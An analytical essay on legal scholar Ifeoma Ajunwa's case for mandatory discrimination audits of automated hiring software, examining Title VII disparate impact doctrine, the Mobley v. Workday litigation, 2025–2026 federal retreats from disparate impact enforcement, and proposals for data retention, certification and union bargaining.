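# Ifeoma Ajunwa's case for mandatory audits of automated hiring systems

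## Why does Ajunwa think lawsuits cannot police automated hiring?

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a legal scholar at Emory University who studies how employers use software to choose and manage workers. In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology while she taught at the University of North Carolina, she argues that American employers who let software screen job applicants have a duty to those applicants to audit it regularly for discrimination. She had already pressed for new rules in a 2019 New York Times op-ed, which called for "new laws and mandates" (extract in Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2019), and in written testimony to a House subcommittee on workers' rights in February 2020. She wants audits because she thinks lawsuits by rejected applicants, the usual American remedy for discrimination in hiring, mostly fail once software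 does the screening.

An automated hiring system is software that sorts, scores, ranks or rejects job applicants. The simplest are applicant tracking systems, which search résumés for keywords. For others, a developer trains a machine learning model on past résumés, and the model then ranks hundreds or thousands of new ones. Ajunwa treats scored video interviews as perhaps the extreme case. HireVue, a leading vendor when she wrote, recorded candidates answering preset questions and scored their word choice, tone and facial movement. The company claimed to capture more than a million meaningful data elements per minute of video. Ajunwa doubts that employers should consider facial expressions, because she knows of no body of research linking them to success at work.

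She writes that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use hiring algorithms, though her source for this dates from 2006. More recent accounts also suggest wide use. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), describes rapid adoption of AI in American workplaces, with many people now applying for jobs through AI screeners. The EEOC enforces federal employment-discrimination law. Some current tools compare whole documents. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the software company Workday sells a feature that extracts the skills from a job posting and from an application and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

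### Applicants who leave no trace

Ajunwa opens with two people who never finish applying. A mother wants a salesclerk's job at a store that is open from nine in the morning to nine at night. Her children are in school until three, so she enters her availability as nine to three, Monday to Friday. An error message says she has not completed the section. She refreshes the page and restarts her computer, but gets the same message and gives up. The other applicant is a 53-year-old man who wants a job that requires a college degree. The menu for his graduation year goes back only to 2000. Someone who graduated that year at 22 would have been about 43 when the article came out, so the menu excludes most graduates older than that.

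Ajunwa says both stories reflect the experience of real applicants. Nobody rejected either person, and the system may keep no record that they tried. If it doesn't, an employer that later counted its applicants by sex or age would count only those who had finished the form.

This silent culling is one of four problems Ajunwa identifies. Employers can also make a discriminatory result look fair by using proxies, which are facts that stand in for a protected trait such as sex or race. Trade secret law shields the systems from outside scrutiny, which lets discrimination go undetected. Applicants also have no control over where their data goes next, so a stored profile might lead to repeated rejections, a danger she calls algorithmic blackballing.

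Amazon's abandoned résumé tool shows how proxies can arise without anyone intending them. The company trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) recounts that the system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing words such as "women's". Ajunwa writes that she cannot believe Amazon set out to discriminate. She focuses on the human choices made before the software read any applications, when people picked the training data, chose which variables to consider and decided how to measure them. She uses the term "automation exceptionalism" for the belief that automated decisions stand apart from human ones and deserve less suspicion.

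Ajunwa argues that even a hiring system that improves on human recruiters needs legal oversight, because the main question in antidiscrimination law is whether a selection method unlawfully excludes protected groups, and how well it predicts performance is secondary. She says her aim is not to argue for or against automated decisions or to find out whether software or people hire better, and she reports evidence in the software's favor. In one analysis of 17 studies of applicant evaluation, a simple equation beat human judgment by at least 25 percent. In another study, a screening algorithm favored "nontraditional" candidates far more than human screeners did.

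### What a plaintiff has to prove

The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A rejected applicant can sue under it on either of two theories.

A plaintiff claiming disparate treatment has to prove that someone intentionally discriminated against them because of a protected characteristic. Ajunwa thinks intent gets harder to prove as automation increases. If she is right about Amazon, a woman whose résumé its hiring tool marked down could not have proved intent, because nobody intended to discriminate.

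Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The Supreme Court recognized the theory in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff has to identify a specific employment practice and show, normally with statistics, that it causes a significantly worse outcome for a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that another selection method would serve the same business purpose with less discriminatory effect.

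The statistics usually start from selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass a given stage. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software forwards 200 of the men and 105 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 35 percent for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, so these figures would help a plaintiff make an initial case. But the calculation requires all four counts, and a rejected applicant has none of them.

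The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC uses to interpret Title VII, and its standing is now in doubt. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to disparate impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the Justice Department that advises other agencies on the law, told the EEOC that its guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

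National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change Title VII and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. But with the federal agency pulling back, enforcement depends more on private suits than it did when Ajunwa wrote, so the weaknesses she finds in them matter more.

### Where the evidence sits

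Ajunwa's doubts about disparate impact suits start from older scholarship that has little to do with software. In a 2006 study of court decisions, the law professor Michael Selmi concluded that disparate impact theory had worked poorly against almost anything except written tests. Sandra Sperino, another law professor, observed in 2005 that plaintiffs face heavy costs at the outset because they need large amounts of data, most of which the defendant holds. They have to get it through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and the defendant has every reason to resist.

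Ajunwa thinks automation makes this worse because the employer controls the only record of what the system did. Many applicants may not suspect that such a system was used. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey that she cites, 57 percent of Americans had heard nothing at all about software that reviews applications without human involvement.

Ajunwa illustrates the difficulty of suing over automated hiring with two cases. In Gladden v. Bolden (2011), Warren Gladden, an African American man, sued NASA for race and age discrimination after its résumé-scoring system, Resumix, did not advance his application despite what he called extensive experience. NASA testified that Resumix did not use race, gender or age, and the court dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence. In Vazirabadi v. Denver Health (2018), Alireza Vazirabadi had answered two questions on an online form. One asked whether he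 was over forty, and in answer to the other, about foreign languages, he said he was fluent in Farsi. The hospital hired a 34-year-old and a 28-year-old for the two jobs he wanted. He sued for age and national origin discrimination, and the court ruled against him before trial because his allegations rested "solely on conjecture".

Two failed lawsuits are weak evidence for a general claim. Either man might have lost even with full access to the records, and Ajunwa does not show otherwise. Still, NASA's testimony would not have settled a disparate impact claim, because a system that ignores race and age can still disadvantage people through proxies, as Amazon's did with women. Settling such a claim would have required figures on how Resumix had treated other applicants, and Ajunwa's account of the case mentions none.

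Trade secrecy makes it harder to examine the hiring system itself. Companies have invoked it to withhold information about their algorithms, and Ajunwa writes that vendors such as HireVue keep their methods secret from both candidates and the employers who buy their services. She doubts that disclosure rules solve this problem. An Illinois law in force since January 2020 requires employers to tell applicants when AI will analyze a video interview, explain how it works and obtain consent. But the law does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, contains no explicit penalties and gives applicants no right to sue. She fears that employers might be able to comply with a single sentence saying that AI will assess the candidate's performance.

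Outsiders could try to gather their own evidence, for instance by sending a hiring site fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's race or sex. Ajunwa sees the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, as an obstacle to this. Such tests usually breach a site's terms of service, and when she wrote, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking those terms exceeded "authorized access" and so violated the Act. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued on behalf of researchers who wanted to run audits and feared prosecution.

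This part of her argument has aged least well. In March 2020, the trial judge in the ACLU's case, Sandvig v. Barr, had already concluded that the researchers' plan to break websites' terms of service would not violate the Act. In June 2021, shortly after her article appeared, the Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States that people exceed authorized access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they merely misuse access they legitimately have. The Court did not decide whether a contract term alone can put an area off limits, so testers still face some legal risk, but much less than Ajunwa describes. Testing has a more stubborn practical limit, because fictitious applications can reveal how a system responds to invented people but cannot supply the selection rates of an employer's real applicants.

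In a 2020 article, Ajunwa also proposed a third cause of action under Title VII, "discrimination per se", to make lawsuits easier to win. Plaintiffs would no longer need to assemble statistics first. They would point to an egregious hiring practice, such as the use of proxy variables likely to harm a protected group, and the employer would then have to prove that the practice did not discriminate. Ajunwa concedes that applicants would still depend on the employer for data, so her main proposals are audits and compulsory record-keeping, both based on a duty of care that she finds in existing law.

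### Mobley v. Workday

The best test of her pessimism is a case that began two years after the article. On February 21, 2023, Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has a disability, sued Workday in federal court in California. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He sued only Workday, not the employers. He claims that Workday's tools discriminate against applicants by race, age and disability, and that Workday is legally responsible because employers have handed part of their hiring over to it.

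Mobley's suit started much as Ajunwa would have predicted. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint, finding among other things that Mobley had not adequately identified an employment practice that caused a disparity, but she allowed him to try again. On July 12, 2024 she dismissed the revised complaint's intentional discrimination claims and its theory that Workday is an employment agency, but let the disparate impact claims proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found it plausible that an algorithm was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the number of rejections and the emails that arrived outside business hours or within an hour of an application. Mobley had found this evidence in his own inbox, whereas Ajunwa's account hardly allows for a plaintiff getting so far without the employer's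 data.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over forty can choose to join. The claim falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Workday objected that employers use its features in different ways and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge answered that common evidence can settle for all of them whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, and that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

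Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" to win the ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The ruling's immediate effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the suit. Workday could still challenge the collective later, on a fuller record.

In June 2026, Judge Lin again refused to dismiss claims against Workday. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported the ruling as a warning to employers. The plaintiffs then asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday says recruiters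 at each employer make the decisions, and that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison would hurt the plaintiffs if it held up in a proper sample, but declarations from people who joined a lawsuit are not a proper sample. More relevant to Ajunwa's argument, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age at all, because the data the plaintiffs obtained in discovery contains no ages. If so, the plaintiffs in an age discrimination case still cannot calculate a selection rate by age from the data they have, even after nearly four years of litigation in a court that can compel disclosure.

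These are one side's arguments, and no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person who joined it will have to pursue the age claim alone.

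## Does employment law already imply a duty to audit?

Ajunwa wants employers to produce the figures that plaintiffs like Mobley struggle to obtain. She could have offered this purely as an idea for new legislation, but Ajunwa also argues that employers already owe applicants a duty to prevent discrimination, and that those who hire by software cannot meet it without audits. Her argument has four steps:

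1. Antidiscrimination law aims at equal opportunity in employment, which takes more than punishing employers who mean to discriminate.
2. It therefore gives employers an affirmative duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination.
3. An employer who uses software to select people can meet that duty only by regularly checking whom the software selects and rejects.
4. So the law requires audits, along with the records that audits depend on.

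In a 2017 essay, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the law professor Pauline Kim argued that the law permits employers to audit their algorithms for bias and correct what they find. Ajunwa builds on this claim but goes further, writing that "the spirit of antidiscrimination law requires it".

Ajunwa bases the duty of care on the work of scholars who have applied tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, to discrimination at work. David Benjamin Oppenheimer argued in 1993 that much discrimination comes from unconscious bias, so a law that requires intent will miss most of it. He thought the Supreme Court had treated disparate treatment like an intentional tort and disparate impact like strict liability, which requires no fault. He saw a basis for negligence in the rule that a plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory way of selecting people. An employer who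 could have used that method but did not has failed to take care, much like one who neglects workplace safety.

Noah Zatz added in 2009 that the source of the harm should not matter. He relied on Dunn v. Washington County Hospital, in which an employee complained that an independent contractor was sexually harassing her, and the hospital did nothing. The appeals court wrote that "the genesis of inequality matters not" and that what matters is how the employer handles the problem. On that reasoning, an employer could not excuse a biased ranking by pointing out that a vendor wrote the software. But the employee in Dunn complained, while applicants often don't know that software filtered them out, so Ajunwa's argument requires a duty to look for discrimination as well as a duty to respond to it.

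Richard Thompson Ford comes closest to supplying a duty to audit. In Ajunwa's account of his 2014 work, Ford thinks the law already creates a duty of care but leaves it largely undefined. He would spell out the employer's duty to avoid decisions that undermine social equality instead of arguing about what "discrimination" means. Ajunwa offers mandatory audits as "one way to delineate" that duty.

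If the duty exists, the third step follows fairly easily. A single application doesn't reveal a selection rate, so an employer who never counts will not learn that its software passes half the men and a third of the women. The Office of Legal Counsel attacked the EEOC's guidelines in its June opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), but conceded in a footnote that employers often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it. The office believes such studies inject race into hiring decisions, while Ajunwa considers them the only way to find out whether race already affects those decisions.

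### From the law's purpose to an obligation

The second step is much weaker. A statute can aim at equal opportunity without requiring employers to do everything that would promote it, and the scholars Ajunwa cites were largely arguing for changes to the law. She describes Ford as calling for "a complete overhaul" of antidiscrimination law. Zatz wanted courts to recognize a separate doctrine alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact.

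Ajunwa also cites Charles Sullivan, a scholar who doubts how far tort law carries over to employment discrimination. He studied Staub v. Proctor Hospital, a 2011 case about a man whose employer fired him because of his military service. The Supreme Court used tort law's definition of intent to decide when a biased supervisor's act makes the employer liable. Sullivan argued that the ruling gave plaintiffs one more thing to prove and left the employer's own duties unclear, though many readers thought it would help plaintiffs. Ajunwa concedes that his analysis raises the question of how far courts can integrate tort law into employment discrimination law, at least without also recognizing the duty she is trying to establish, a duty to prevent discrimination.

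Courts have not moved reliably in her direction since. In August 2025, in Bivens v. Zep, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected the negligence standard that the EEOC and most other appeals courts had used when a customer harasses an employee. It held that the employer is liable only if it wanted the harassment to happen or was substantially certain that it would. The duty of care had been best established for harassment by outsiders, so the ruling is a bad sign for extending that duty to software.

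Even a court that accepted the duty might not order audits. A negligence claim normally requires that someone's carelessness harmed the plaintiff. An employer that never audited its software would not be liable if the software happened to treat every group alike, because no one would have been harmed. And an applicant harmed by biased software can already bring a disparate impact claim without proving carelessness. Ajunwa wants an obligation that applies before anyone sues, and that normally requires a statute or regulation.

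Existing law may even discourage voluntary audits. At the last stage of a disparate impact case, the employer loses if it "refuses to adopt" a less discriminatory alternative, and an employer that has never looked for one can argue that it did not refuse. A plaintiff might also obtain audit results through discovery. Ajunwa says that audits will "enable litigation", so few employers would volunteer for them. If she is right about their value, that is a good reason to make them compulsory.

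No federal statute expressly requires employers to audit hiring software, and no court appears to have read Title VII as requiring it. The nearest federal equivalent is in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule. Under the Guidelines, employers with more than 100 employees should determine at least once a year whether the selection process for each job has an adverse impact on any sizable racial, ethnic or sex group. This amounts to an annual internal audit, whatever technology the employer uses. Skipping it does not by itself violate Title VII. The main sanction is that federal agencies may infer an adverse impact from the missing data if a group is also underrepresented in the job.

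States and cities have gone further by writing new rules, and New York City requires audits outright. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant when someone sues over an automated hiring tool, and employers must keep the tool's data for four years. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies that use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

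Under these rules, Ajunwa's argument seems to work better as a case for legislation than as a reading of Title VII. The Regulatory Review similarly presents her article as a recommendation that legislatures mandate audits. Legislators can require employers to collect data on the grounds that Congress wanted to remove unjustified barriers to employment and that nobody can detect some of those barriers without data. They do not need to find a duty of care in Title VII to do so.

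### Discrimination per se

*The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020) contains Ajunwa's other legal proposal, a "discrimination per se" claim that would make employers defend egregious hiring practices. The claim would cover proxy variables that have only "the potential" to harm protected groups, so a plaintiff could shift the burden of proof before anyone had measured harm.

This would have helped someone in Gladden's position, who knew which system had scored his résumé but not how it had scored other applicants. It would also encourage audits without requiring them, because an employer who had to prove its software fair would need data on its results.

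It is hard to decide which practices count as egregious. Many ordinary facts about an applicant, such as a home address, a college or a gap in employment, correlate to some degree with race, sex or age. Employers might have to defend almost any screening tool if the potential for harm is enough, and plaintiffs would again need statistics if it isn't. Courts could not easily adopt the proposal on their own either. Title VII explicitly requires the plaintiff in a disparate impact case to demonstrate that a particular practice causes the disparity, so Congress would have to amend it.

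### Can an employer act on what an audit finds?

An audit is of little use to applicants if the law bars the employer from fixing the problems it finds. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that one city's attempt at a fix was itself discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters written exams for promotion. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent of both Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. A group of firefighters who had done well, most of them white, sued.

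The Court ruled for them, five to four. New Haven had discarded the results because of race, and that was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate impact case. The ratio alone did not provide that basis. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. So an audit that finds a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself legally justify an employer in discarding its hiring results because of race.

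Kim argues in reply that Ricci does not stop an employer from revising a tool for future use, when nobody has yet earned a result under it. New Haven's candidates had already studied for the exam and taken it when the city threw out the results. The opinion supports her, because the Court wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for people of all races. An employer who audits last year's hiring and changes the software for next year's applicants looks much more like a test designer than like New Haven. An employer who reruns last month's applications to get a different shortlist is at greater legal risk.

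Title VII also limits the kinds of changes an employer can make. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting test scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't add five points to every woman's score, even in a tool nobody has used yet, but the ban doesn't prevent it from repairing the graduation-year menu in Ajunwa's example or dropping a variable that doesn't help predict job performance. It is less clear, for example, whether a developer may train several models that predict performance equally well and choose the one with the smallest racial gap. Every applicant would face the same model, but race would have influenced the choice of it. Kim's argument supports allowing this, but the ban predates such tools, and courts have not settled how it applies to them.

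The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, treating even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its direct support includes a Supreme Court passage about decisions by government actors and a dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case, so a private employer could dispute this view. But a law that required employers to correct disparities would be easier to attack on this theory than a voluntary correction, because the government would be requiring the change. A law that required employers only to measure and report disparities would be less vulnerable.

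Employers have also lost a legal defense. In its 1979 guidelines, the EEOC told employers to begin with a "reasonable self analysis" of whether their practices had an adverse impact. If they found a reasonable basis for acting, they could adopt practices to eliminate that impact, including some that took race or sex into account. Employers who relied on the guidelines in good faith had a defense if sued. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines on June 29, 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that the defense is gone. Under Ajunwa's scheme, employers would follow a similar sequence of checking and correcting, now at greater legal risk than when she wrote.

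### Federal policy since 2025

The stated aim of Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025, was to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). A president cannot repeal part of a statute, but he can influence which cases federal agencies pursue. In an internal memo that September, the EEOC told staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact.

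The agency's current enforcement plan confirms the shift. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC justified ending disparate impact investigations partly by ranking intentional discrimination as more egregious. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Workers must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. They can go to court once it closes the charge, but they lose an investigator with the power to demand the employer's records.

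The June 2026 opinion would also make disparate impact cases harder to win. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that common selection methods such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would let employers defend a practice by showing that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose. A plaintiff who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it was equally effective, taking its cost into account. Under that standard, a vendor's plausible explanation of why its software predicts performance might be enough to defeat most claims.

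But Title VII has not changed, and employers can still be liable under it for disparate impact. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not bind courts, though defendants will probably borrow its arguments. The opinion also does not address age claims, such as the collective claim against Workday, because age discrimination does not raise the same constitutional problem.

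The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, but the proposal was still under White House review in October. The federal government has already stopped using the Guidelines in its own hiring rules. That change took effect on July 31 and has little practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

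A separate proposal to end the Guidelines' record-keeping duties could matter more to Ajunwa's scheme. Title VII requires employers to keep records relevant to whether they have discriminated, but it leaves the EEOC to specify which ones. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop collecting annual reports on the race and sex of employers' workforces. Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, as the records kept under the Guidelines can. If the EEOC ends the Guidelines' record-keeping duties too, employers in states without their own rules could have much less of the data an audit needs, even though disparate impact would remain illegal.

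## What would employers, auditors and unions have to do?

Ajunwa wants the law to let companies use only hiring systems that keep data on everyone they screen out, including people who never manage to submit an application. *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2020), her statement to the House subcommittee, already combined mandatory data retention with a federal audit requirement. A year later she criticized the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill from congressional Democrats, for proposing audits without requiring companies to keep the data needed for them.

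An EEOC rule already requires employers to keep the job applications they receive for at least a year. Ajunwa's proposal would therefore make the most difference to people whose applications never reach the employer.

### Counting people who never finish

Suppose 100 women and 100 men start an application. A faulty form blocks 40 of the women, and 30 of the other 60 advance to an interview. All 100 men finish, and 55 advance. If the system keeps only completed applications, the employer will calculate selection rates of 50 percent for women and 55 percent for men. The impact ratio is 0.50/0.55, or 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer counts everyone who started, the rate for women falls to 30 percent and the ratio to 0.30/0.55, or 0.55. Even an honest auditor would miss this disparity if the only records available were of completed applications.

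Ajunwa told the EEOC in January 2023 that a major retailer's form had required unlimited availability from her and a co-author, even for a part-time job (*Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*). The mother in her article faced the same obstacle.

Counting everyone who starts an application can mislead too. People also abandon applications because they lose interest or find another job, and if women did so more often, the lower ratio would overstate the form's harm. The system would need to log where each person stopped and what error message appeared. The law would also need a broad definition of an applicant. In 2004 the EEOC and other federal agencies proposed counting online job seekers as applicants only if they had followed the employer's standard procedure for applying, a test that the 40 women might fail.

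Even these records begin too late to catch some bias. *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021) describes an employer that uses one tool to invite people to apply and another to rank their résumés. If the first tool mostly invites men, the second can rank the résumés fairly and still produce a mostly male shortlist. Ajunwa notes that software can steer job advertisements toward particular groups, but a record of who opened the form cannot identify the people who never saw the advertisement.

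To calculate any of these ratios, the employer has to know which applicants are women. Paper applications once came with a tear-off sheet for demographic information, which staff removed before passing the rest to whoever made the decision. The EEOC said in an informal 2002 letter that these sheets were lawful, partly because employers have a legitimate need to track who applies. Many online forms already ask for this information but let applicants decline to answer. Ajunwa proposes a software version of the tear-off sheet that would require applicants to state their age, race and gender, and would lock the answers away from decision-makers until they had made the hiring decision. It would record applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the data in Mobley's case.

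Ajunwa does not specify where in the application the sheet should come. To capture people who give up halfway, it would have to come first, so applicants would need to disclose their race and age before seeing the company's other questions. Some may find that alarming, even if the notice explains the embargo. The embargo also does not remove proxies for these traits from the rest of the application, so it does little to prevent discrimination, though it helps the employer measure it.

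### Audits by the employer

With the records in place, large employers would have to check their own hiring outcomes regularly for disparate impact. Ajunwa models these internal audits on those in banking. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, said in its 2001 guidelines that a bank's internal auditors must be independent of its everyday controls. American regulators advise that these auditors report directly to a committee of outside directors, so that managers can't pressure them. Under this model, a personnel department that chose hiring software could not also audit it, and bad results would go to the board.

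Ajunwa wants auditors to check the software's predictions as well as its selection rates. A model can "overfit", learning accidental patterns in its training data that do not recur among real applicants. She also thinks audits could help employers who want a more diverse workforce, for example by revealing that few qualified minority candidates apply.

Ajunwa does not specify how large a "large" employer is or how often it would have to audit. The comparison with banks is also incomplete, because government examiners inspect banks and their internal controls, but she gives no agency that job for hiring audits.

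HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, argued that a company should audit its own algorithms continuously and not depend only on an outside firm. Dipayan Ghosh, a former privacy official at Facebook, had no confidence in internal reviews because the public cannot tell whether a firm's decisions are biased if only the firm can test them. In 2021, Ajunwa proposed requiring both kinds of audit. She cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires independent outside auditors for companies' accounts and makes company officers certify their financial reports.

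### The Fair Automated Hiring Mark

External teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists would periodically audit an employer's hiring algorithms. They would promise to protect trade secrets, an approach Ajunwa considers quicker than waiting for Congress to change intellectual property law. An employer that passed could display a Fair Automated Hiring Mark on its website and in job advertisements. She takes the idea from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jennifer Brown, who proposed a similar mark for employers that promised not to discriminate by sexual orientation.

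Ajunwa considers two possible certifiers. One is the EEOC, which would approve hiring platforms before anyone could lawfully use them. Every employer would face the same rules, and none could opt out. But certification would take a lot of the agency's time and money, and the companies it regulates might sway its decisions in their favor. A new president can also change the agency's direction. Ajunwa's example is an Obama-era rule requiring employers to report pay by race and sex. The EEOC's acting chair under President Trump suspended it in 2017. The agency's retreat from disparate impact since 2025 is a stronger example.

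Her other candidate is a private body modeled on LEED, the certification program for environmentally friendly buildings. It could start sooner and would be less exposed to elections. But its income would come from the employers it certified, and Ajunwa concedes that it might approve them without real scrutiny. She replies that its certification would have value only while job applicants trusted it, and that applicants could expose misconduct online. That reply is hard to reconcile with her own account of how little rejected applicants can see.

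Ajunwa also argues that employers would have less reason to capture a private certifier because their relationship with it would be voluntary. But she wants external audits to be mandatory, and she does not resolve the conflict. If the audit were compulsory and only the certification mark were optional, every employer would need an auditor willing to pass its hiring system, so the relationship would no longer be voluntary and the safeguard would be lost. If the audit were optional too, the employers with the worst software could avoid it.

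Her article came out soon after a real audit that illustrates the difficulty. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's video assessments were unfair and deceptive. HireVue denied wrongdoing but stopped scoring facial expressions. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, an outside firm.

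That audit covered only "pre-built" assessments for candidates early in their careers, such as college students. It left out the custom assessments HireVue designs around a client's own measures of job performance, where Ajunwa thinks an algorithm is more likely to reproduce an employer's past bias. The auditors wrote that the use they had examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. If that use was only a small part of the business, Ajunwa argues, the audit was "practically insignificant". She wanted an audit that examined the most common uses and reported, for each, who had applied and how each group had fared.

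She did welcome HireVue's decision to seek an outside audit, and the auditors flagged accents and the length of answers as possible sources of bias. But she wrote that the case might be the best argument against third-party auditing, and concluded that such audits need common standards and perhaps a government mandate with fixed procedures. Two years later, in comments on the EEOC's enforcement plan, EPIC (2023) still complained of "the inconsistency and weakness of most audits" of hiring systems.

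Standards would have to specify what auditors test as well as which products they examine. Sloane and colleagues argue that measuring bias is not enough, because some tools rest on claims with little scientific support. Software that supposedly detects trustworthiness in a face could pass men and women at the same rate and still give the employer no useful information.

### What unions could negotiate

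Ajunwa would give unions a say in which facts about an applicant count as evidence of ability. She suggests the Uniform Guidelines as a standard, though the EEOC now proposes to rescind them. The guidelines let an employer validate a selection method by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait important to the work. Validation generally requires an analysis of the job, and union members who do that job could contribute to that analysis.

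She hopes this would rule out criteria with only a "nebulous correlation" to performance and leave those that cause people to do better. The Guidelines are less strict, since a significant correlation with important parts of the job can be enough. A union would have to win the stricter standard in bargaining. In 2023 Ajunwa asked the EEOC to require all three kinds of validity for every variable in a hiring system, a standard few systems could probably meet.

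Ajunwa mentions a video game that measures qualities such as "social intelligence" and conscientiousness as one alternative to standardized tests. She cites scholars who think such games would reduce discrimination. But a game needs validating as much as a written test does, and Sloane and colleagues include game-based assessments among the products that vendors promote without regard to whether they measure what the vendors claim.

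Unions would also negotiate what employers may do with applicants' data and how long they may keep it, which is Ajunwa's main defense against algorithmic blackballing. She imagines a man named John who applies to a large corporation, whose platform builds a profile of him and rejects him. Years later he applies for a different job there, with a new credential and better communication skills, but the platform uses the old profile and rejects him again. If the platform sells the profile, other employers may also reject him because of it. Profiles can also contain mistakes, particularly when vendors add material from social media and data brokers. Ajunwa cites a 1982 case in which a credit bureau had attached another man's bad credit history to an applicant with the same name.

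John is hypothetical, and Ajunwa does not document a real case of blackballing by a hiring platform. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute behind the 1982 case, limits who may buy reports on applicants and lets people dispute errors in them, so her claim that no law prevents platforms from selling applicant data needs qualifying. It's not settled, though, how far the Act covers scores from hiring software. Banning stored profiles would not end repeated rejection, because if many employers use the same model, it can score the same résumé badly each time without keeping any data on the applicant. Either a stored profile or a shared model could explain Mobley's rejections.

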